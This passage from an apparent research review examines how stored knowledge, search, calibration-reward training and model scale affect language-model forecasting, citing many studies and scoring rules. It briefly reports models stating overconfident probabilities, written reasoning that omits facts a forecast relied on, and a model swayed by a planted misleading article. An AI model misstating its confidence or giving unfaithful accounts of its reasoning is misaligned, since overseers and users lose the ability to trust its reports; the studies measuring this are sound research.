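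In the main result, based on 4,897 answers to 1,264 questions, a model with an average grade of 1 on similar questions had a Brier score 0.065 lower (better) than if its grade had been 0. The link disappeared when the researchers replaced the similar questions with dissimilar ones, questions from other subjects or a random shuffle.

However, these answers were not really forecasts. The paper's appendix shows that the questions the models "predicted" came from the same 2023–2024 set. Based on the paper's stated cutoffs, nearly all the outcomes fell within the period the training data covered, and the models were told to use any genuine memory. Because of this look-ahead contamination, the result mainly shows that a model that remembers one event well also tends to remember similar events.

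The same problem affects the paper's claim that false memories do more damage than gaps. A model's Brier score was 0.020 higher for each of the ten events it remembered wrongly rather than partly correctly, and 0.007 higher for each event it could not recall. The appendix defines the Brier score only for the resolved questions, so although the claim is plausible, this result is weak evidence that false memories harm forecasts of the future.

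A second test used 1,350 questions that were still open and would close between September 2026 and the end of 2029. The models could not have seen the outcomes. Because the outcomes were still unknown, the researchers again measured how far each forecast was from the market price. Better memory of similar events was associated with forecasts closer to the market price, but the effect was small. An increase of 0.1 in the average grade was associated with a decrease of about 0.003 in squared distance, and the average distance was 0.074.

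The link also depended on the method of analysis. It was statistically significant for squared and absolute distance (p = 0.008 and 0.003), but not for a logarithmic measure that penalizes confident disagreement more heavily (p = 0.38). It was also not significant when the researchers compared different questions within a subject and adjusted for how uncertain the market was (p = 0.64). The analysis counts 1,897 separate markets, though the researchers say they collected only 1,350.

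The adjustment for uncertainty matters because some prices are much easier to match than others. The models' forecasts were closest to market prices on elections, where the models recalled facts well, and furthest from them on companies, where they recalled facts less well. But an election market may include many candidates with almost no chance of winning. A model can come close to a price of 1% with very little knowledge, while a price near 50% leaves more room for disagreement.

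Even a reliable link between recall and forecasting accuracy would not prove that remembering outcomes improves forecasts. When the training data covers a subject heavily, a model has more outcomes to remember and more explanations of how such events unfold. The explanations alone could improve its forecasts. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge this and present recall as a way to identify where a model is likely to forecast poorly, whatever the cause.

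The paper's data also can't show whether better recall improves discrimination or calibration. It splits each model's Brier score on the past questions into Murphy's three components, but these don't combine to give the reported score. For Claude Opus 4.7, they give 0.218, while the reported score is 0.102.

### Knowledge gaps and forecasting gaps in science

To separate missing knowledge from poor foresight, Wu and colleagues compared each model's scores on 500 scientific advances without search, with search limited to material from before its cutoff, and with unrestricted search. They defined two gaps:

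Knowledge gap = score with limited search − score without search

Forecasting gap = score with unrestricted search − score with limited search

The limited search is meant to supply facts the model lacked or failed to recall, so any improvement from it would measure missing knowledge. Any further improvement from access to later material would measure what the model could not foresee from the earlier evidence.

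For advances before the cutoff, the knowledge gap was larger on most tasks, and for advances after it, the forecasting gap was often much larger, especially for predicting dates. Wu and colleagues conclude that access to knowledge is not enough for models to forecast well.

A simpler explanation for why the two gaps change places is the date when each advance was published. If scientists published it before the model's cutoff, the limited search can find the paper, so finding the answer counts toward the knowledge gap. If they published it after the cutoff, only the unrestricted search can find the paper, so the same improvement counts toward the forecasting gap. The gaps would therefore change places even if models used evidence perfectly. The knowledge gap after the cutoff is more informative, because the limited search cannot reveal the answer. That gap was usually positive but modest,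 which suggests that extra background facts improve forecasts somewhat.

The study also tests stored knowledge more directly by comparing advances published before and after each model's training cutoff. A model's training data could include the earlier papers, so a model that had learned them well should have done much better on those advances, but the models tested did little better. GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the yes/no questions correctly for advances before its cutoff and 49% for those after it. When choosing the technical route from four options, it was right 83% of the time before the cutoff and 79% after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about six points lower on routes after its cutoff but three points higher on the yes/no questions. Either the models had not retained most of these papers, or they remembered them too vaguely to distinguish a real finding from a slightly altered one.

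Simple rules beat all six models on two of the tasks. On the yes/no questions after the cutoff, always answering no would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models. On dates, where a perfect answer scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.27, while naming the average publication date for every advance would have scored 0.86. The date comparison is unfair because nobody could have known the average beforehand, but it shows how widely the models' guesses were scattered.

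The models also did not predict dates best in the fields where they identified technical routes best. On average, they chose the right route for 64% of biology advances and 53% of AI advances, but their average score for dates was 0.27 in biology and 0.48 in AI. Knowing how a field works appears to be separate from knowing how fast it moves, although publication dates may also be more predictable in some fields than in others.

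### When the model knows the subject by name

Stored knowledge matters most clearly when a model has a lot of it about the subject of the prediction. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), language models estimated how accurately various AI systems would answer the questions in a benchmark. Given eight sample questions, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked most pairs of systems correctly. Almost all of Claude's ability to do this came from being given the system's name. Because the sample questions stayed the same, this result comes close to isolating the effect of Claude's stored knowledge about the systems.

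A model may remember published results for systems from before the cutoff, so later systems are the more interesting cases. The models ordered fewer of these pairs correctly, but still did better than they would have by assuming that newer systems are more accurate. They presumably recognized the developer or an earlier version and judged the new system by it. This is the base-rate reasoning that broad knowledge ought to support. It is also an easy case, because the system's name is a direct clue to the relevant facts, and questions about a war or a drug trial seldom include one.

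## What do search and calibration training add to stored knowledge?

Comparing different models cannot separate knowledge from reasoning. Another approach is to change one model without adding to its stored knowledge, so that any improvement in its forecasts must have another cause. Researchers have tried this by giving models news to read before they answer and by training them to state better probabilities.

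### How stored knowledge ages

A model's stored knowledge grows more outdated after its training cutoff. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to turn daily news from January 2020 to December 2024 into 31,510 questions, about half true/false and half multiple-choice. One question was which state would report the second known human case of bird flu in the United States. Over the five years, the tested models' accuracy fell by 21.55% on the true/false questions and 11.33% on the multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles could raise their accuracy, but it still declined over time.

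Part of this decline comes from losing remembered answers as well as useful background, since the models had probably read about many of the earlier events. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. The questions were about equally hard before and after the cutoffs, with early human forecasts on Metaculus scoring 0.232 before and 0.243 after. The models averaged 0.11 before and 0.24 after. Losing remembered answers would produce a sudden jump like this, whereas stale background knowledge should make forecasts worse gradually.

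*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence of a gradual decline. Accuracy fell month by month from May to August 2025, although each month had only 47 to 94 questions.

Knowledge can also be thin just before the cutoff, because people are still writing about recent events when developers collect the training data. *LibEvoBench* (2026) measured this with programming libraries, whose versions have exact release dates. Scores on features that changed between versions fell by 4.8 points across releases before the models' cutoffs and by another 8.3 points across later ones. Scores on stable features stayed flat. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the more capable models knew more at every date but did not stay current for longer, because all three declined at almost the same rate.

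Knowledge of how a disease works stays useful for years, unlike last year's opinion polls. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), models ranked possible drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug would act on, without search. The study checked the rankings against later clinical trials. The models' AUC, the chance of ranking a real hit above a miss, fell by only 0.007 after their cutoffs, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The format of the test also matters, according to research cited in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026).

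### What search adds

Chi and colleagues tested six models on questions that had opened after the models' cutoffs. With stored knowledge alone, the models answered 58.7% correctly. Letting them search articles dated before the simulated forecast raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 68.8%. Asking them to map out causes and effects before answering, without search, did not improve accuracy, which was 56.6%.

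Search raised scores by 6 points for GPT-4o and by as much as 21 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the other models in between. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored about the same without search, but with search GPT-5.4 scored 67% and GPT-4o scored 59%. The two models answered different sets of questions, but the comparison suggests that a stronger model can forecast better because it uses new evidence better, even when its stored knowledge gives it no advantage.

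Chandak and colleagues also found that search helps, even though they excluded all news from the month before each answer became known. Giving models five short passages raised accuracy by 9–18% across different makes and sizes, and adding more passages helped little.

Search helps most when it finds text that names the correct answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, published in July 2026, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. The model's accuracy was 86–94% when the news mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% when it did not. This gap probably overstates how much a better search engine would help, because events are easier to predict when newspapers have already named the eventual outcome. Still, it shows that the model could usually pick the right answer out of a text but often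 failed when it had to supply the answer from stored knowledge.

Reasoning did little to make up for missing evidence. When made to answer without reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter version of the model gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions and stated almost the same confidence. Full reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

They then sorted the questions by how widely the model spread its probability over different answers before reasoning. In the most uncertain third, it was right 9% of the time without reasoning and 13% with it. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the model's candidates. On Metaculus, by contrast, all eight models did better with more reasoning. Those models were much larger and may have been better at using reasoning to recall facts or weigh the news.

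### When added news makes forecasts worse

More information does not always improve forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 yes/no questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six subjects. The models answered once from stored knowledge and once after reading up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

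| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all subjects, accuracy slipped from 64% to 62%. Each subject has so few questions that a single answer moves a model's score by four points, so the ranking of subjects is uncertain. GPT-5, however, did as well or better with news on every subject, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. The harm came from the other three models. (The study's Brier scores are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, it could not have scored worse than 0.34.)

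Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and identified three recurring failures:

- **Overweighting rumors.** One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model said no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. It switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely, although no government had put one into effect.
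- **Drifting definitions.** Another question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. From stored knowledge, a model correctly took this to be an academic program that usually opens applications then. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so the model answered a question about the wrong event.
- **Overweighting recent events.** A model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, because the index had been struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days remained. After reading excited reports about record highs, it changed its answer to yes.

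In all three examples, stored knowledge had given the right answer and the news displaced it. A base rate or a sense of how slowly governments act can be more useful than the latest headline, but only if the model gives it enough weight.

Models can also rely too readily on a source. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* planted one misleading article among the real ones for each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, the 8-billion-parameter model cited the misleading article and its forecast changed as a result. On only 15%, it mentioned the article but its forecast was not swayed. A forecaster that depends on search therefore needs a way to judge sources, and background knowledge could help.

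### What internal states show about confidence

Besides weighing evidence badly, a model can state the wrong confidence afterwards. The same study examined this problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works, without changing the model. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model's final answer would be right, then compared the probes' estimates with the confidence the model stated.

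The best probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe corrected most of this overconfidence.

However, the probe was no better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both rated a correct answer higher than a wrong one about 76% of the time. The probe's advantage may be less mysterious than the study's title suggests, because the probe had learned from a record of right and wrong answers, and anyone with that record could have relabelled "93%" as "70%". The study did compare a probe with relabelled confidence on math problems, using a model that already had calibration training, and the relabelled confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125 versus 0.143).

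Results from a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, provide better evidence that useful information is lost before the model states its confidence. Its probe ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence, and reduced the calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102.

A model's written reasoning also sometimes leaves out facts that its forecast depended on, so it is an unreliable way to identify them. The researchers removed news articles from the prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, removing one article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 23% of those cases the reasoning did not noticeably change.

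### Rewarding honest confidence

One cause of overconfidence is how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

When training gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a model whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know, so it learns to guess. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score either. An answer, right or wrong, scores the same at 99% confidence as at 20%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models became more overconfident after this kind of training.

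Their remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. It earns the usual point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its confidence, as in the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, then

Expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

= p² − (q − p)²

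The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest on average by stating its own probability, p. Its average score is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model can therefore report its confidence honestly without giving up accuracy.

The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, even including the point for correctness, so the model would still do better with the absurd answer.

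Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to detect that evidence was missing. The table also shows average results on six other tests of facts, mathematics and reasoning.

| Training | Correct | Calibration error | Correct, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
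|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary training seems to have produced a model that claimed certainty almost all the time, since a model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. It also improved discrimination. The model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time after RLCR, but no more often than chance after ordinary training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

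Telling the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty achieved much less, lowering its error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of only 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that step. But on unfamiliar tests, the RLCR model's average error was 0.21, which is too large to take its stated probabilities at face value.

### Training small models on the news

Those experiments used questions with known answers. Chandak and colleagues applied a similar reward to forecasting. They had a language model write about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. One sample question, from a later period, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. After they removed ambiguous questions and those that gave away their own answers, 52,183 remained. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of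 Qwen3 on these and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, and called the result OpenForecaster.

RLCR's reward gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, earns an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, while a non-answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a second point for correct answers, which raises the expected reward in this example to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. The extra point does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so honest confidence still earns the highest expected reward.

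On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. It also gave more correct answers than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, though some other large models were slightly more accurate. But GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

Part of what the models learned was specific to a type of question. In an earlier experiment, training only on yes/no questions barely improved forecasts on open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes/no forecasts. Training may also have added some newer facts to the model's stored knowledge, along with better forecasting habits, because it included recent news and rewarded correct answers about recent events.

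Training on real outcomes is also inefficient, because outcomes are partly luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is one in six, but on any single roll, a forecast of either 0% or 100% will earn a higher reward, depending on the result. Levy simulated this problem with arithmetic questions whose answers served as the probabilities of random outcomes. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as it did without the randomness, but in another it learned little more than the required format.

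Levy therefore trained models to read short summaries of current information and then match the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the traders' prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much larger and had a later knowledge cutoff. However, Levy did not show that the smaller model was also better at predicting the events themselves.

### A small model that learned to search

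*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) combined calibration training with search. The model chose its own searches and which pages to read, whereas earlier projects had supplied the articles in advance. It could make up to three searches per question, and several filters were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. The model then received a reward based on the Brier score of its forecast.

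The researchers used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions for training and 265 later ones for testing. They chose only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90% at least a week before the outcome, and they hid the price from the models. The trained model was a version of Qwen3.5 that has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The larger models had the same tools and limits. The table gives Brier scores.

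| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced at 30–70% |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen3.5 | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |

The small model scored better than every larger model in the test and cost about 5% as much to run as Opus 4.5. But its lead over Opus was 0.002 on the full set and 0.007 on the uncertain questions, which could easily be chance with so few questions. The test also left out the strongest models available in October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

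Every model did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, and much worse than the market. The questions were hard, and the filters sometimes blocked useful pages, but these results are not evidence that any of the models forecasts well. Training did make a small model less overconfident, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The average number of searches it attempted per question fell from 3.8, which was over the limit of three, to 2.25. Before training, it failed to submit a forecast on 21% of questions; afterward, it submitted one almost every time.

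Calibration improved by about the same proportion, from 0.170 to 0.103, when the experiment was run without search, so this improvement did not require better searching.

### Calibration without the facts

A model can even learn to express uncertainty about subjects its calibration training never covered. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an RLCR-style reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA, a quiz of obscure facts.

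The training taught the model no new facts of this kind. It answered 6.2% of the questions correctly before and 5.8% after. But its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. On that last measure it beat Grok 4 (66%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (56%), which both answered about half the questions correctly.

This is the clearest case of one ability improving while factual knowledge stayed the same. The improvement in discrimination matters more than the lower calibration error, which the model could have achieved by lowering its confidence in every answer. The model was also still far too confident, since a calibration error of 0.46 implies an average confidence of roughly 50% in answers that were right about 6% of the time. Extensive knowledge and good calibration can go together. GPT-5 answered many more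 questions correctly (44%) and also did much better on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.10 and a ranking accuracy of 84%.

Calibration learned from forecasting can also carry over to factual questions. After training on news questions, OpenForecaster was better calibrated on SimpleQA and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Neither study tested whether calibration learned on mathematics improves forecasts of real events. Forecasting is harder because a forecaster must judge how uncertain the event is as well as how reliable its own memory is.

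### Do small forecasters still depend on stored knowledge?

Someone who thinks broad knowledge drives good forecasting could reply that even these small models store many facts. Each learned from a vast amount of text before it was trained to forecast, and most also had access to news. Qwen3.5 can store more than its 3 billion active parameters suggest, because its facts may be spread across all 35 billion parameters.

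One of Afifi and colleagues' published examples supports this reply. The trained model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Before seeing any search results, it estimated 15%, based on what it remembered of Trump's first term. The filters then rejected the pages it tried to open, and it finished at 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast was good, and most of it came from stored knowledge. But old knowledge also misdirected the search toward Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, although the question was about events two years later.

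Information can also matter more than training. When Afifi and colleagues gave the models the market price, the larger models' Brier scores improved by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04, several times more than any gain from training. The two can also reinforce each other. In an earlier project by Jeen and colleagues (2026), which Afifi and colleagues summarize, training raised a large model's forecasting score by 7 points with research material and by only 3 without it.

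These findings show that forecasting models need relevant information but don't have to store it in their parameters. They can be given market prices and recent news, and more stored knowledge of old facts is a poor substitute for either. Stored knowledge still helps a model interpret what it finds, as the MATS example shows. It is unknown how much a model needs, because these studies did not vary what models had learned before their forecasting training. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on texts with more or fewer facts, then giving them all the same calibration training and news.

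## When do more capable models forecast worse?

Inverse scaling means that more capable models do worse on a task. *Inverse Scaling* presents 11 examples collected through a public contest. One proposed cause is that larger models tend to repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, so stored knowledge can hurt performance. Some inverse scaling disappears in still larger models.

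In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger reported that more capable models were worse at forecasting how large some quantities would become, a pattern called inverse scaling. These quantities, such as epidemic cases or prices in a housing bubble, grow faster and faster and may suddenly turn. More capable models did better on yes/no questions, so the finding depends heavily on how researchers score a forecast.

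### Scoring a range of outcomes

Merrill and colleagues showed each model the past values of a series and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a future value. For example, a forecaster whose 90th percentile is 300 cases sees a 90% chance of fewer than 300.

Pinball loss, also called quantile loss, scores a single quantile. Let τ be the stated chance (0.9 for the 90th percentile), q the forecaster's level and y the outcome. Then

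loss = τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below q

Lower pinball loss is better. At the 90th percentile, each unit by which the forecast is too low adds nine times as much loss as each unit by which it is too high. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, raising q by one unit reduces the loss by τ when the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 − τ when the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a τ chance of falling below q, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the quantile they believe.

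Suppose the outcome is 100. A forecaster whose 90th percentile was 300 has a loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, and one whose 90th percentile was 3,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 2,900 = 290. The two may still score the same on a yes/no question. If both put their 10th percentile at 50, both give a 90% chance that the outcome will exceed 50, and both get an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

The higher forecast may still be reasonable. If the outcome had been 3,000, the first forecaster would have lost 0.9 × 2,700 = 2,430 and the second nothing. If 100 and 3,000 were the only possible outcomes, the higher forecast would be the better choice whenever 3,000 had more than a 10% chance.

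The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most x, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the squared term is the Brier score of a yes/no question about that threshold, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so five quantiles are enough to approximate it. Unlike the Brier score on a yes/no question, which cannot exceed 1, the CRPS has no upper limit, so one very inaccurate forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

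### Game worlds and artificial epidemics

The first test used ForecastBench-Sim, the set of computer-run Freeciv games. Its questions come in pairs. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one question is how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240, and the other is whether it will have more than 25.

Merrill and colleagues correlated the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the yes/no questions, the correlation was +0.45. On the range questions about the most distant turn, 210 turns ahead, it was −0.42, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. Both correlations are statistically significant, since the threshold with 26 to 29 models is about 0.38.

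The pattern came from quantities that can collapse. At that horizon, the correlation was −0.46 for a civilization's treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and +0.12 for the overall score. Only the treasury result was significant on its own. Treasuries were also the least stable quantity, falling more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. For the four quantities that can collapse, the combined correlation over the two longest horizons was −0.51 (95% interval −0.75 to −0.17).

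The correlations might have had opposite signs because the question types differed. To rule this out, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' five quantiles into probabilities of exceeding a single threshold and calculated Brier scores from those. The correlation became +0.50. More capable models therefore did better under one proper score and worse under another, even though the answers were the same.

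A second test used artificial epidemics. In the standard model, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and the number of new infections per day is

new infections = β × S × I ÷ N

where S people out of N are susceptible, I are infected, and β measures how easily the disease spreads. Infections grow faster and faster at first, then slow down as susceptible people run out. In each of 50 series, an intervention also cut β by 30–70% partway through. The models saw 60 daily figures from the rising phase, without being told what they were, and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.57.

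For comparison, Merrill and colleagues made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. They report the result of this control inconsistently, as no correlation in one place and as +0.52 and +0.59 in others, but more capable models did not do worse in any version. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. A sudden fall is therefore not enough to produce inverse scaling, and the growth before it also has to accelerate.

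### Size and post-training

Models from different companies differ in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also tested four versions of Llama 3.1: a base model and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model is trained only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Each model continued the series of numbers ten times, and the spread of the continuations served as its forecast. The table gives the median CRPS 210 steps ahead; lower scores are better.

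| Model | Artificial epidemics | Straight-line control |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training made the error more than ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Even after the researchers removed the most extreme results, the large post-trained model's average error was about 36 quadrillion cases, in populations of at most a million, because its forecasts kept multiplying the number of cases. Forecasts 16 steps ahead did not have this problem.

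This is the clearest evidence that greater capability itself can make forecasts worse, but the numbers had no labels, so the larger model could not use the additional facts it knew. The experiment also cannot show which part of post-training is responsible.

### Measles, COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation

The pattern also appeared in real data. For COVID-19 figures from 60 countries, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.49. Merrill and colleagues also found inverse scaling in house prices in 19 American cities and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but they treat these results only as evidence of the effect's direction because the samples are small. They found no clear relationship for influenza.

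The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because their growth was known to have ended. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that scoring only cases in which an extreme event happened rewards forecasters who overstate its probability. Similarly, scoring only booms that ended favors forecasters who always expect a boom to end. These three tests therefore can't show how often more capable models would do worse in practice.

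The measles test mostly avoids this problem. It covers 1,339 state measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, which is nearly all the American seasons with usable state records. The correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 for 20 weeks. But without three models from the French company Mistral, the 16-week correlation weakens to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

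In most cases, the upper quantiles of the measles forecasts were too low, which also complicates Merrill and colleagues' explanation. They attribute the inverse scaling to more capable models raising their upper quantiles to follow the growth. At 16 weeks, though, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. Lee and colleagues emphasized this error when they re-examined the forecasts in November 2026. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. More capable models set higher upper quantiles, so they were better calibrated on this measure.

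Most of the forecasts were probably too low, and a few were far too high. Five of the 28 models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while some of the best averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. Because the CRPS grows with the size of a miss, a few extremely high forecasts can determine a model's rank. A hospital planner would care about this fault, but it is different from more capable models being worse on a typical season.

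### Does it help to know what the numbers are?

In the main tests, the models saw numbers without being told what the numbers measured. A person who learned that they were measles cases would know that outbreaks peak and fade, so Merrill and colleagues checked whether naming the subject removed the inverse scaling.

| Subject | Effect of naming it |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | The pattern reversed, and more capable models did better |
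| House prices | The pattern weakened |
| Measles | The pattern weakened |
| Artificial epidemics | The pattern weakened |
| Hyperinflation | No improvement |

The COVID-19 result may be the weakest evidence that knowledge helps, although it appears to be the strongest. The models' training data included text from after the pandemic, so the more capable models may simply have recalled more accurately when the waves peaked.

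The artificial epidemics are more informative because no model could have read about them. Describing the numbers as an epidemic still weakened the inverse scaling, presumably because the models then used their knowledge of how epidemics develop. Memory probably contributed less to the measles result than to the COVID-19 one, since weekly counts for one state in the 1930s are obscure. In a smaller test that named the disease and covered eight seasons, the correlation was −0.25 at 16 weeks, compared with −0.40 for unnamed series from all 35 seasons. The two sets of seasons differ, so naming the disease may not explain the whole difference in correlation.

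Hyperinflation is the most puzzling case. Merrill and colleagues asked four models directly what was happening to each country's economy at the time, and the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the models correctly described the boom before the collapse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the four, identified all 12 episodes. Yet telling the models the country and the subject didn't improve their forecasts, and telling them explicitly that the trend might break made the forecasts worse.

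In one example of this failure, the model wrote in its reasoning that a currency reform might end the inflation, but the numbers it gave did not account for that possibility. It had identified a relevant fact but failed to turn it into a probability.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that models can have the right background knowledge without using it in their forecasts. The currency-reform example supports this, but the 48 direct questions are weaker evidence than they appear. Those questions tested whether a model knew that a country had hyperinflation, which on its own is a reason to expect prices to keep soaring. A forecaster also needs to know how long hyperinflations usually last and how abruptly they stop. The questions did not test this, so the models may have lacked the most useful fact.

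### Facts about simulated worlds

The November version of ForecastBench-Sim gives better evidence on how knowledge relates to forecasting. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, many of them newer, on three simulations: Freeciv, an epidemic simulator and Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the same saved moment with different random numbers, so they could compare a forecast with the range of possible outcomes instead of a single result.

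The researchers also gave the models 206 statements about how Micropolis works, to mark as true, false or unknown. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "unknown" scored zero. Models with higher scores also made better yes/no forecasts about events of middling probability in the game. After the researchers controlled for general capability, this correlation was still 0.59. It was 0.49 for forecasts of ranges, with an interval that just included zero, and only 0.12 for rare events.

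So models that knew more about how a particular system works tended to forecast it better, even among models of similar general ability. This is one of the most direct comparisons of knowledge and forecasting, but it has weaknesses. The score rewards admitting ignorance as well as knowing facts, although adjusting for how often models answered "unknown" hardly changed the results. Claude Fable wrote the statements and also got the highest score. Models that know more about Micropolis may also differ in other ways that help them forecast.

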